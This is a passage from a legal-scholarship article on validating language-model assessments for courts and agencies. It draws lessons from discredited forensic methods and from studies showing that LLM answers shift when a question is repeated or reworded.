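Suppose a workers' compensation agency wants a language model to read medical files. Before the agency can measure how often the model is wrong, it has to choose a specific question for the model to answer. "Reading medical files" is too broad to test, but the agency could test the model on "Does any treating doctor state that work caused this injury?" A good score on that question would not show that the model can estimate how long the worker will be disabled. PCAST made the same point about DNA analysts, who may do well on samples from one person and badly on mixtures from several.

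The test files should resemble the agency's real ones, including crooked scans, handwriting and notes in other languages. Mikros describes research in which software for identifying authors did significantly better on English than on Greek, even though the same people had written about the same topics in both. The agency also needs enough files from each group it cares about. If 5 percent of claimants are cash workers, a random sample of 300 files will include about 15 of them. Even if the system makes no errors on those 15, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is about 18 percent.

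The agency then has to keep the model version, prompt, settings and any search tools the same, because a change to any of them may change the answers. It should choose them before it sees the results. If staff try 40 prompts on the same 300 files and report the best score, part of that score is luck. They can adjust the prompt on one set of files, but they should measure the error rate on another set they have not used.

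To establish the correct answers, two experienced officials could read each file separately, without seeing the model's answer, and a third could settle their disagreements. The model shouldn't see the officials' answers either, so someone should check the files for anything that reveals the result, such as a file name like "denied_claim_0412" or a letter from a later appeal.

Contamination is a similar problem that arises earlier, during training. If the training data included the test questions and their answers, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. For example, a test might contain 300 insurance disputes, 200 of them from published decisions in the training data. If the model gets 98 percent of those right but only 85 percent of the 100 new disputes, its overall score is about 94 percent, but a policyholder with a new dispute should expect 85 percent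 accuracy. Confidential agency files are safer test material than published cases, and decisions made after the model's training are safer than older ones, provided the model can't look them up online during the test.

This conflicts with another PCAST requirement, that researchers make their data available so other scientists can check their conclusions. Once researchers publish the questions, developers may train the next model on them. The easiest solution is to let independent reviewers examine the files in confidence and publish only those that no future test will use.

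Even a sound test can go out of date without anyone noticing, because a company may replace the model behind a product or rewrite its hidden instructions while keeping the product's name. An agency that doesn't know which version produced an assessment can't tell whether the published error rate applies. It can ask for a dated version that the company promises not to change, and regularly rerun a set of files with known answers to check that the version has stayed the same.

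Published results seldom meet all these conditions. According to Mikros, Hu and colleagues used language models, including Llama 3, to identify the authors of film reviews and blog posts. The models chose the right author from ten candidates about 85 percent of the time, well above the 10 percent expected from guessing. But the researchers knew that the true author was one of the ten. A prosecutor who wants to prove that a defendant wrote a threatening letter can't assume this, because the letter may come from someone the police have never considered. PCAST criticized some bite-mark studies for the same design, because it tends to make false matches look rarer than they are. A threatening letter may also be much shorter than a blog post, and its author may have tried to disguise their style. The 85 percent figure supports further research, but a jury can't infer from it how often the model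 would attribute a letter to the wrong person.

### When nobody has the right answer

The agency can answer its question about the doctor's statement by checking the file, but the file doesn't settle whether the worker deserves an exception to a filing deadline. Many legal questions likewise require judgment. PCAST accepted that some experts can rely on experience for such judgments, as when a surgeon considers whether another doctor acted appropriately in the operating room. That allowance is harder to justify for a language model, because its track record is nearly all the evidence about its judgment.

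Ulery and colleagues had the same difficulty with fingerprints. They knew which prints matched, but no one can say for certain whether a smudged print is clear enough to support a conclusion. They therefore kept the word "error" for conclusions that contradicted the known source, and on the question of clarity they reported how far examiners agreed. Something similar would work for language models:

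| Question | What to compare the answer with | What a test can report |
|---|---|---|
| Does the contract have an arbitration clause? | The contract | False positives and false negatives |
| What is the house worth? | A later sale price | How often the estimate misses by more than, say, 10% |
| Does the asylum summary leave out an important event? | A list of events that independent readers made beforehand | Omissions and inventions per file |
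| Does this project deserve a grant? | The views of several reviewers | Agreement with the reviewers, next to their agreement with one another |

The grant question is the only one in the table where "error rate" is the wrong term. If reviewers agree with one another on 70 percent of applications and the model's assessments match theirs equally often, the model behaves much like another reviewer. But the reviewers may all be undervaluing unusual projects.

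Evaluative questions often include factual ones, which can be tested. Before deciding whether a project deserves money, a reviewer has to know what it would cost and whether the applicant has finished earlier projects. A model that gets these facts wrong in 10 percent of applications is a poor basis for a decision, however reasonable its recommendations sound. Testing a model on these facts is therefore useful, but the agency still has to decide who should judge whether a project deserves the money.

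### Cost, secrecy and new versions

Good tests are expensive, mainly because people have to establish the correct answers. If two officials each spend two hours on each of 300 files, the work takes 1,200 hours. An agency with 100,000 claims a year can afford this, but a party to a lawsuit over $40,000 can't. For forensic methods, PCAST recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no stake in the results, run evaluations and publish its findings every year. A public body could do the same for common legal tasks, and once it had the correct answers, it could test each new model cheaply. Without public tests, a strict testing requirement would be hardest on people such as a tenant who can afford a chatbot but not a surveyor.

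Companies may also object that testing would expose their trade secrets. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (2021) distinguishes systems that are opaque because their makers keep them secret from those that are opaque because they are so complex. A black-box test can evaluate both kinds. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, compares such tests to software validation, in which the tester may know nothing about the code but knows what result to expect from the data. The company has to give testers access to the system and let them publish their findings, but it can keep the code secret. The trade-secret objection is stronger against the enhanced discovery that Cheng and Nunn propose, though a judge can reduce the risk by limiting who sees the material. Access to the inner workings is still useful, because a test can miss a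 flaw that affects only cases unlike those in the sample.

The most serious of these objections is that models change quickly. The fingerprint study that Hicklin and colleagues published in April 2025 dates from 2022. Fingerprint examination changes slowly enough for the results to remain useful, but a company might replace a language model several times in three years. Defenders of testing can answer that most of the delay comes from recruiting examiners and waiting for them to finish, whereas a language model can process 300 files in a day. Preparing the files takes longer, but the agency can do that before a new version comes out.

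Skipping the new test would be risky because a newer model can do worse on a particular task, even though newer models are usually better on average. In Posner and Saran's choice-of-law experiment, GPT-4o got one case in ten wrong, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about a year later, got one in two wrong. An agency can keep using the version it has tested while it checks the new one. If the company withdraws the old version before the agency has finished, officials will have to decide the claims themselves in the meantime.

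## What discredited forensic methods show about screening by judges

Judges could have demanded this kind of testing long before language models existed. Under *Frye*, and later *Daubert*, a trial judge could exclude a forensic examiner's testimony if the examiner had no good evidence that his method worked. Judges almost never did this for several methods that juries heard about for decades, and the problems came to light only through DNA testing and the work of outside scientists. Anyone who expects judges to screen AI assessments well should be able to explain why they would do better than they did with those methods.

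### Hair and bite marks

FBI examiners used to compare hairs from crime scenes with a suspect's hair under a microscope and tell juries how well they matched. In 2012, after DNA testing had cleared several people convicted partly on this evidence, the government began to review old cases. By April 2015, reviewers had checked 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony pointed to the defendant. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases* reports that examiners made erroneous statements in 257 of them, or 96 percent. At least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of the defendants had already been executed.

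These numbers reflect a widespread practice rather than the carelessness of a few examiners. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015), 26 of the FBI's 28 hair examiners overstated their findings, and they trained 500 to 1,000 state and local analysts to do the same.

The 96 percent is the share of trials in which an examiner claimed more than the science supported, not the share of hairs that examiners matched to the wrong person. Wisconsin Watch (2017) describes the main kinds of error, which included claiming that a hair could only have come from one person and attaching a probability to the match. Examiners had no data for either claim because there was no database showing how common any type of hair was.

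An earlier FBI study, which PCAST cited, is a better guide to accuracy. Examiners had found 80 pairs of hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, and DNA testing showed that 9 pairs came from different people. An examiner could honestly have told a jury that two hairs looked alike and that about one in nine such pairs comes from different people. That would have been useful evidence, though much weaker than what juries heard.

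Bite-mark analysis had even less support. The National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed its scientific foundations in a 2022 draft, finalized in 2023 with minor changes. According to Forensic Resources' summary of the review, the data did not support any of the field's three premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin accurately records any distinctive features, and that analysts can accurately capture and interpret the marks. A dentist's care in an individual case could not make up for this lack of evidence.

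### How judges responded to the scientists

In 2009, a National Academy of Sciences committee co-chaired by a federal appeals judge published a study of forensic science as a whole. The committee concluded that nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method other than DNA analysis could consistently trace evidence to a particular person or source. It also blamed the courts, calling them "utterly ineffective" at dealing with the problem.

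Chief Justice Matthew Fader (2023), in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, describes how courts' treatment of firearm matching changed. In this method, examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether a particular gun fired them. Before 2008, most courts readily admitted this evidence, and in 2007 a federal judge let an examiner claim "a 100% degree of certainty." After the Academy's criticism, some judges prohibited claims of certainty but still let examiners declare a match. PCAST's 2016 report led a minority of judges to impose stricter limits.

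In 2010, Judge Paul Grimm recommended letting a firearms examiner testify to a match without saying how certain it was. In 2018, after reviewing newer research, he allowed an examiner to say only that the marks were consistent with the gun. He presumably set a stricter limit because he had better studies to rely on, not because he had become better at evaluating the marks himself.

The earlier compromise probably did little for defendants. If an examiner tells a jury that a bullet came from the defendant's gun and mentions no doubt, most jurors will assume there is none. Many people in the field rejected the scientists' criticisms, and Stuckey (2025) notes that associations of prosecutors and crime laboratory directors disagreed with PCAST.

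### A revolver in Maryland

In August 2012, Maryland police found Kobina Abruquah's roommate dead with five gunshot wounds, and recovered a Taurus revolver that Abruquah said was his. Scott McVeigh, a police firearms examiner, testified that the revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment from the scene. The trial judge had barred him from claiming certainty, so he stated his conclusion without saying how certain he was.

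In McVeigh's method, an examiner first compares features that all guns of a certain model share, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, and then looks for finer marks that may be unique to one gun. He declares a match if he sees "sufficient agreement," which roughly means more agreement than the best ever seen between different guns. The method sets no minimum number of matching characteristics, and McVeigh wouldn't say whether he had ever relied on as few as two. Some factory tools also leave the same fine marks on a whole batch of guns, and no published standard explains how to recognize these marks.

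The state's best evidence was the low rate of false matches in studies. Ames Laboratory, a federal research center, tested 173 examiners in a study it completed in 2020. When two bullets came from different guns, examiners declared a match 0.7 percent of the time and correctly ruled one out 33.8 percent of the time. In the other 65.3 percent of comparisons, they answered "inconclusive," and the error rate depends heavily on how one scores those answers:

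| How to score "inconclusive" | Error rate for bullets from different guns |
|---|---|
| As a correct answer | 0.7% |
| Leave it out | about 2% |
| As a false match if the examiner leaned toward a match | 10.1% |
| As an error in every case | about 66% |

*Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) finds that researchers almost always use the first method. David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for Abruquah, used the last one. He calculated a 53 percent error rate for bullets across matching and non-matching pairs, and compared the examiners to someone flipping a coin. Treating inconclusive answers as errors goes too far, because an examiner who says she can't tell has not accused anyone. PCAST's approach to fingerprints, which excludes inconclusive answers, seems fairest if researchers also report how common those answers are.

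Even that figure may not apply to real cases. The examiners knew that "inconclusive" would never count against them, and Fader found no evidence that they choose it as often in casework. If they reported their leanings as matches when the police wanted an answer, the rate could be closer to 10 percent.

The Ames researchers defended "inconclusive" as the right answer when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion. Fader replied that examiners hardly ever chose it in studies where they knew every bullet had a match in the set. In one such study, examiners made no false matches in 10,455 comparisons and failed to reach a conclusion only eight times. Whether examiners answer "inconclusive" therefore seems to depend on the design of the test as well as on the marks.

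The Ames researchers also sent examiners the same sets again without telling them. With bullets from different guns, examiners gave the same answer, out of five possible, 65 percent of the time, and a second examiner agreed with the first only 31 percent of the time. Many of the differences were between kinds of "inconclusive," so combining categories improves agreement, but it is still poor for evidence that could decide a murder trial. Before these results came out, McVeigh had testified that the method's repeatability was "not in question."

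The Supreme Court of Maryland reversed Abruquah's conviction by a vote of 4–3. A firearms examiner may tell a Maryland jury that marks on a bullet are consistent with a particular gun, but the evidence in this case did not support the examiner McVeigh's unqualified testimony that the gun fired it. Chief Justice Fader, writing for the majority, also accepted the trial judge's high opinion of McVeigh's honesty and care. This matters because McVeigh was neither careless nor lying, which are the faults that cross-examination is good at exposing.

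Justice Michele Hotten's dissent argued that the trial judge had considered the right factors and that the higher court should have deferred to him. AFTE, the examiners' professional association, complained that the majority had minimized the jury's role and given only vague guidance about what counts as "unqualified testimony." The complaint about vagueness is reasonable, since jurors may not hear much difference between "consistent with this gun" and "from this gun."

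A newer study tested 49 examiners on 3,156 comparisons. *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), by the Bullet Black Box Working Group, made up mostly of firearms examiners, warns that any single error rate from that study is likely to mislead, because the results varied so much with the gun, the ammunition and the damage to the bullet. Results also varied by gun in the Ames study, where examiners correctly matched 90 percent of bullet pairs from Beretta pistols but only 57 percent of those from Rugers. The court had little information about how a Taurus would compare.

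### Why judges didn't notice sooner

**Judges asked practitioners whether the method worked.** Firearms examiners overwhelmingly accept firearm matching, and for a long time courts considered only their view. Fader thought the relevant community should also include scientists with no stake in the answer, since examiners depend on the method "for [their] livelihood." With those scientists included, he found that general acceptance weighed neither for nor against the method. Including outside scientists can also lead a court to reject a method. By the 1980s, courts and forensic scientists widely accepted a technique for tracing bullets by the chemical composition of their lead, but Maryland's highest court rejected it in 2006 after other scientists had undermined it.

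**AFTE members reviewed many of the supporting articles.** These articles appeared in the association's own journal, whose reviewers checked grammar and technical content. Fader concluded that the reviewers mainly checked whether an article followed the association's theory, not whether the theory was right. The two strongest studies, both by Ames Laboratory, had not appeared in any journal when the trial court considered them.

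**Courts have relied on earlier rulings instead of evidence that a method works.** In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court allowed bite-mark testimony while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people from bites. The bite was unusually deep, and the court thought jurors could check the comparison themselves. Later courts cited the case to admit testimony about much less distinct marks. Similarly, in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), Judge Lemieux held that precedent required him to treat firearm matching as reliable as a matter of law. Law360's *Conn. Justices Order New Trial Over Gun Residue Science* describes a murder case in which the trial judge wrongly refused to hear a challenge to gunshot-residue evidence.

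Canadian judges have done the same. Sara Gordon, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, found that Canada's courts had admitted firearm matching for nearly 100 years based largely on examiners' own claims about it (Legal Theory Blog, *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms Evidence in Canada*, 2026).

**Examiners knew too much about the case.** In a 2006 experiment, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The examiners didn't recognize the prints, and the researchers told them that this was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. They were asked to ignore that information. Three said that the prints did not match, one said that there wasn't enough information, and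 one repeated the original answer. Five examiners are too few to show how often such information changes a conclusion, but the experiment shows that experience doesn't prevent it.

McVeigh testified that bias wasn't a concern in his field because examiners don't receive details of the investigation. But when a second examiner checked a match, she already knew the first one's conclusion. In nearly 50 years of work, James Hamby, an expert for the state, had never heard of a second examiner disagreeing with the first. He seemed to regard this as a sign of reliability, but given how often examiners disagreed in the Ames study, it more likely means that the second check wasn't independent.

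### Same gun, different judges

An Oregon case shows that the admission of firearms evidence can depend on which judge screens it. After a 2018 shooting outside a nightclub, police found a Taurus handgun in a home where they believed Odell Adams was living. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing it as a felon, but the judge excluded the firearms examiner's conclusion and Adams was acquitted. A state judge then let two other examiners testify that the Taurus had fired cartridge cases found at the scene, and the jury convicted Adams of unlawful use of a weapon. The charges were different, so the firearms evidence may not explain both verdicts.

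In *State v. Adams* (2025), Judge Egan reversed the convictions. He accepted that many examiners match bullets to guns more often than chance would predict. But because each examiner applies unwritten personal standards, he concluded that the method was not scientifically valid and that presenting it as science would mislead jurors. He also pointed out that error rates differ among examiners. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports that 13 examiners made almost half of the clear errors in the second Ames study.

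A century after courts began hearing this evidence, judges still disagree about whether it is good enough. The law may change again soon. Oregon's highest court has agreed to review *Adams*, and the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) took up a similar question in February 2026.

### Software for mixed DNA

DNA software had a better start. When several people have touched a gun, their DNA mixes, and an analyst has to work out whose is there. In one rape case, analysts who knew that a witness had implicated the defendant said they could not exclude him as a contributor to the DNA. In 2011, Dror and the biologist Greg Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other analysts without telling them about the witness. One agreed with the original analysts, twelve excluded the defendant, and four found the data inconclusive.

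Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix replace much of this judgment with a calculation. They estimate how probable the DNA data would be if the suspect had contributed to the mixture, and how probable they would be if an unknown person had contributed instead. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data | suspect contributed) / P(data | unknown person contributed)

A ratio of 10,000 means that the data are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if he did not. It does not mean that the odds of guilt are 10,000 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence and because he may have touched the gun innocently.

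Scientists can test these programs by mixing DNA from volunteers, so they know exactly who contributed and how much. In 2016, PCAST found good evidence of reliability for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. It wanted more tests beyond that range and more studies by people other than the developers. Firearms examiners had no equivalent to this kind of limit, which a judge can use because a lawyer can check whether the sample in the case falls inside it.

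The programs can still give different results. In a 2016 New York murder case, TrueAllele's results were inconclusive, but STRmix's pointed to the defendant. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence because the police laboratory that produced the data had not validated the program for its own procedures. This was good gatekeeping, and the judge only had to ask whether anyone had tested the program under the conditions in which the police had used it, which didn't require understanding the statistics.

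Defendants have also fought for access to the source code. In *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court approved TrueAllele even though the developer had kept the code from the defense as a trade secret. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a defendant was entitled to inspect TrueAllele's code under a protective order. The New Jersey approach seems better, because such programs do contain mistakes. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error in STRmix had affected the figures in 60 cases.

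In the 2021 draft of NIST's review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues concluded that laboratories had not made enough data public for outsiders to judge how reliable their methods were. So independent scientists couldn't see important evidence about even the best-tested of these forensic methods. NIST received 63 sets of comments on the draft and published the final version more than three years later, in December 2024, with a supplement on the validation data and proficiency tests that are publicly available.

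### Cybercheck

Cybercheck, an AI tool that Global Intelligence sold to police, shows what can happen when a vendor supplies little more than an accuracy figure. It searches public information on the internet and reports where a suspect's devices were at a given time. According to NCJA, its creator, Adam Mosher, said it was more than 90 percent accurate, and nearly 300 agencies had used it in almost 8,000 cases.

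In one Ohio case, attackers shot three people on August 2, 2020. Cybercheck placed the suspect, Phillip Mendoza, at the scene on August 20, 18 days after the shooting, and gave its accuracy as 93.13 percent, according to the AI Incident Database. A company can't justify two decimal places without a large set of cases in which the suspects' locations were independently known. WIRED reviewed hundreds of pages of records and found that Cybercheck had provided demonstrably wrong or unverifiable evidence in prominent cases. Outside specialists said public sources couldn't have supplied much of the information in its reports.

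Courts did exclude some Cybercheck evidence. A New York judge barred it in 2023 because prosecutors hadn't shown that it was reliable or well accepted, and an Ohio judge blocked it after Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose how it worked. Ohio prosecutors later dropped Cybercheck reports from several murder cases, including the one against Phillip Mendoza. But the judges could act only because defense lawyers challenged the reports. Police also use such tools to choose whom to investigate, and a judge may never learn about that.

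### Applying the factors to language models

The history of forensic evidence suggests that judges screen a method reasonably well when someone has already tested it, and badly when they have only practitioners' assurances. Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707 both let a judge ask for tests, but neither ensures that tests exist. Morvillo Abramowitz's *AI Takes the Stand* describes mixed results so far when courts apply Rule 702 to AI evidence.

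Suppose an insurer offers a language model's conclusion that a worker's back injury existed before his accident. The insurer might argue that the model is generally accepted because thousands of claims departments use it. Firearms examiners made the same kind of argument, but as Judge Schopf reasoned in *In re Weber*, wide use doesn't make a result admissible. Following Fader, a judge should also consider the views of doctors who treat back injuries and researchers who evaluate AI systems. Under *Kumho Tire*, the judge should look at whether they accept the model for this particular task. Often no such expert community will have formed yet, and the judge should then give general acceptance little weight in either direction.

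Peer review is also harder to interpret for a proprietary model. Reviewers of a company's paper can check its statistics, but they usually can't inspect the training data or the model's internal numbers. They can still properly review a test of the model if the researchers disclose the exact version, the prompts, the scoring rules and every answer. Other researchers should then be able to repeat the test, but only until the company withdraws that version. A paper that reports only that "our system agreed with physicians 94 percent of the time" is closer to an article in AFTE's journal, even if it appears in a better one.

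Egan's reasoning in *Adams* would count against a language model in one respect, because nobody can write down the standard by which the model decides that an injury is old, just as examiners can't write down theirs. His other concern, that every examiner has a different error rate, is much less serious for a fixed version of a model that a court can test directly. To measure McVeigh's personal error rate, researchers would have needed him to spend a long time examining thousands of bullets.

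A model is cheap to retest once somebody has prepared the files, and this is where the comparison with forensic science is weakest. Testers can remove irrelevant facts, such as the worker's criminal record, and see whether the conclusion changes. They can also mix test files with real claims so the results reflect ordinary use. In 1985, a judge who wanted an error rate for hair comparison would have had to wait years for it. Testing a model is faster, so a judge today can reasonably ask an insurer why it hasn't measured the model's error rate.

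Like the debtor in the valuation example, a worker with access to the model can also test it himself. His lawyer could add a missing scan to the file and see whether the model's conclusion changes. Abruquah, by contrast, almost certainly couldn't have obtained bullets from other revolvers made in the same batch as his, which would have been the best evidence against a match. If the insurer refuses access, as Mosher refused to explain Cybercheck, a judge has a good reason to exclude the model's conclusion.

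However, cheap testing is not necessarily honest. Firearms examiners took regular proficiency tests, but McVeigh knew of nobody in his laboratory who had failed one, and Hamby said the profession had asked the testing company to keep the tests as inexpensive as possible. A vendor that sells to insurers has a similar reason to prefer an easy test.

Precedent could cause more trouble with language models than it did with bite marks. Human teeth and skin are the same as when *Marx* was decided, but the model behind a product may change while an appeal is pending. If an appeals court approves the product by name, lower courts may apply the ruling to a version that nobody in the case tested. A ruling against the product could equally exclude a much better later version. Judges can reduce both risks by stating which version they considered, what task it performed, and which test results persuaded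 them.

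## Whether the answer changes when the question is repeated or reworded

Suppose an insurer asks a language model whether a worker's back injury existed before his accident, and the model answers yes. If the worker's lawyer puts the same question to the same version of the model the next day, it may answer no. Its conclusion may also change if she asks instead whether the injury was new. A judge who sees only the insurer's printout can't tell whether the model would give that answer nearly every time or only about half the time. In *In re Weber*, Copilot's numerical answers to a repeated question differed by only about 0.3 percent, but any change in a yes-or-no answer reverses the conclusion.

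### Asking the identical question again

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested repeatability on 500 hard cases, all federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They used a language model to reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They also changed the names, because the models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. Then they asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, with the temperature set to 0.

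| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, which makes the models look more erratic than they would in ordinary use. A model with a 1 percent chance of departing from its usual answer on each run would depart from it at least once in 20 runs about 18 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions on which nearly all the answers agreed.

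A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers weighed the arguments differently, as one would expect on questions that had divided federal judges. A court therefore can't detect the inconsistency by reading the model's reasons. Checking against a second model would not reliably detect it either, because only 24 questions produced conflicting answers from each of the three models.

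Newer models have replaced all three, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic. Their verdicts changed 2 to 9 percent of the time when researchers repeated the request, added a string of random characters, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. The researchers chose items on which models were likely to be uncertain, but none of the tasks involved legal questions, and the measure differs from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, so it is hard to say how much repeatability has improved.

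Two tests on legal documents suggest that some of the problem remains. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions about contracts several times under different conditions. Repeated answers disagreed in 6 of 90 comparisons under one condition and 9 of 90 under another. The model was right every time on 21 of 30 questions, and on some of the others it gave the same wrong answer every time.

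Longer outputs give a model more chances to vary. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments, then ran it again with the same prompts, model version, temperature and random seed. The two runs listed the same issues for only 30 judgments. For each of the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. An asylum officer who relied on a single summary of a claim might never learn that a second run would have included another ground for protection.

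### Why identical prompts give different answers

Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences can change which token ranks first. These differences arise because a computer rounds as it adds, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

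Companies process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the result. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but a user's request may land in a different kind of batch each time. The answer to a question about someone's injury can therefore depend on how busy the service was. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified batching as the main cause of this variation and wrote software that removes it, and some programs that run language models have begun to adopt the fix.

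Rounding matters most when the probabilities of the possible answers are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much a token's probability shifted between runs and found negligible effects near 0 or 1 but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99 percent will nearly always give the same answer again, but at 51 percent a tiny change can reverse the answer.

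Making a model repeatable would not make its answers less arbitrary. Suppose that at temperature 1 a policyholder has a 60 percent chance of a favorable answer with one wording of her question and a 40 percent chance with another. Two runs of the same wording would disagree 48 percent of the time. At temperature 0, the model always gives the likelier answer for each wording, so repeated runs never disagree, but whether she gets a favorable answer depends entirely on which wording is used.

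Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, asked Qwen3.6-27B to choose the better response in each of 40 pairs, using 48 versions of the instructions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the chance that two identical requests would disagree from about 35 percent to 0.6 percent. The part of the variation that came from wording rose nearly fivefold, although from a low level. Even if a vendor truthfully advertises that its product always gives the same answer to the same question, a court would still need to know whether rewording the question changes the answer.

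### Landscaping and physical restraint

Some judges have already consulted chatbots about the meaning of words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline was sued, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping." The court decided the case without settling what the word meant, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote separately to suggest that language models might help with such questions. A clerk had asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping," and then whether installing the trampoline qualified. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes to the second question.

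Newsom's argument was cautious and fairly reasonable. Judges who look for a word's ordinary meaning want to know how people use it, and models learn from a wide range of writing, from doctoral dissertations to gossip columns. Judges can already pick whichever dictionary suits them, and they rarely explain why they chose a definition. A judge who uses a chatbot can at least publish the question and the full answer, as Newsom did.

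Later in 2024, he returned to the subject in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether to apply a longer sentence because he had "physically restrained" someone. Newsom put one question about the phrase's ordinary meaning to three models, ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but they consistently defined the phrase as requiring tangible force, either through bodily contact or with some device. He took encouragement from this common core. (The court applied the longer sentence anyway.)

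Thirty runs are much better evidence than one, but they all used the same question. They show that the models would repeat their definition of "physically restrained", but not whether a differently worded question would have produced a different definition.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein put Newsom's questions from *Snell* to GPT-3.5 in *Generative Misinterpretation* and got the opposite answer about the trampoline. The answer depended partly on how the model had happened to phrase its definition of landscaping just before. When the definition ended its list of examples with "other features," the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as landscaping as to exclude it. When the definition contained the phrase "ordinary meaning," the model tended to exclude it.

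They also reexamined a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to demonstrate the value of language models. The agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife filed, withdrew her petition, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman's model gave a probability of about 95 percent to "second" and less than 1 percent to "first." A later OpenAI model gave "first" more than twice the probability of "second." That answer also changed with the wording of the sentence the model was completing. In "the ___ filing," "first" was twice as likely, but in "the date of the ___ filing," "second" was five times as likely.

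When asked about the dispute as a multiple-choice question, the models tended to choose option A, regardless of what it said. GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but they were nearly twice as confident in their answers when the spouse filing for divorce was called Jennie and the one paying Mark. All of these models are old, and newer ones may handle the agreement better. But nobody could have predicted the effect of the names from reading the answers, so a court would need tests to learn whether a current model has similar quirks.

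### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested wording on a larger scale by generating 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions from Arbel and Hoffman. He found that the answers varied considerably across several models, but five disputes are too few to represent contracts in general.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used more disputes and fewer wordings. The study asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 short scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one scenario, a GPS unit was damaged in a car accident and the policy covered "accessories." Each question came in nine forms. Some asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the answers ordered "yes or no" or "no or yes." Others asked whether he was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement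 about coverage, or offered options A and B.

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a scenario and a model, at least two forms of the question produced opposite conclusions. For Llama 70B, changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" shifted the share of scenarios judged covered by 44 percentage points, and by 46 points in the version trained to follow instructions.

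The figure of 2,061 sounds worse than it is, because a combination counts even if only one of its nine forms produces a different answer. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, at least seven of the nine forms agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Some of the forms would also confuse people. For example, few lawyers would ask a witness whether she disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But even without the four forms that caused the most trouble, the remaining forms all agreed in only 33 percent of cases.

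Purushothama and colleagues then compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 Americans from an earlier survey. GPT-4 did best. With the plain yes-or-no form, and a cutoff chosen using the survey results, its probabilities matched the majority's view in 83 percent of scenarios. Always choosing "covered" would have matched the majority in 61 percent. The survey didn't put all nine forms of the question to people, so we can't tell from it whether their answers would have varied less with the wording than the models' did.

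The study focuses on models with little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because it tests the theory that reading a great deal of English is enough to reveal ordinary meaning. It is good evidence against that theory, which was central to Newsom's argument, but weaker evidence about the chatbots a judge would use today.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ask whether some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the evaluation methods, including how researchers score answers, instead of the models. An answer that changes after a rewording might also have changed with an identical repeat of the question. If a model contradicts itself on 8 percent of identical repeats and on 10 percent of rewordings, the new wording accounts for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points.

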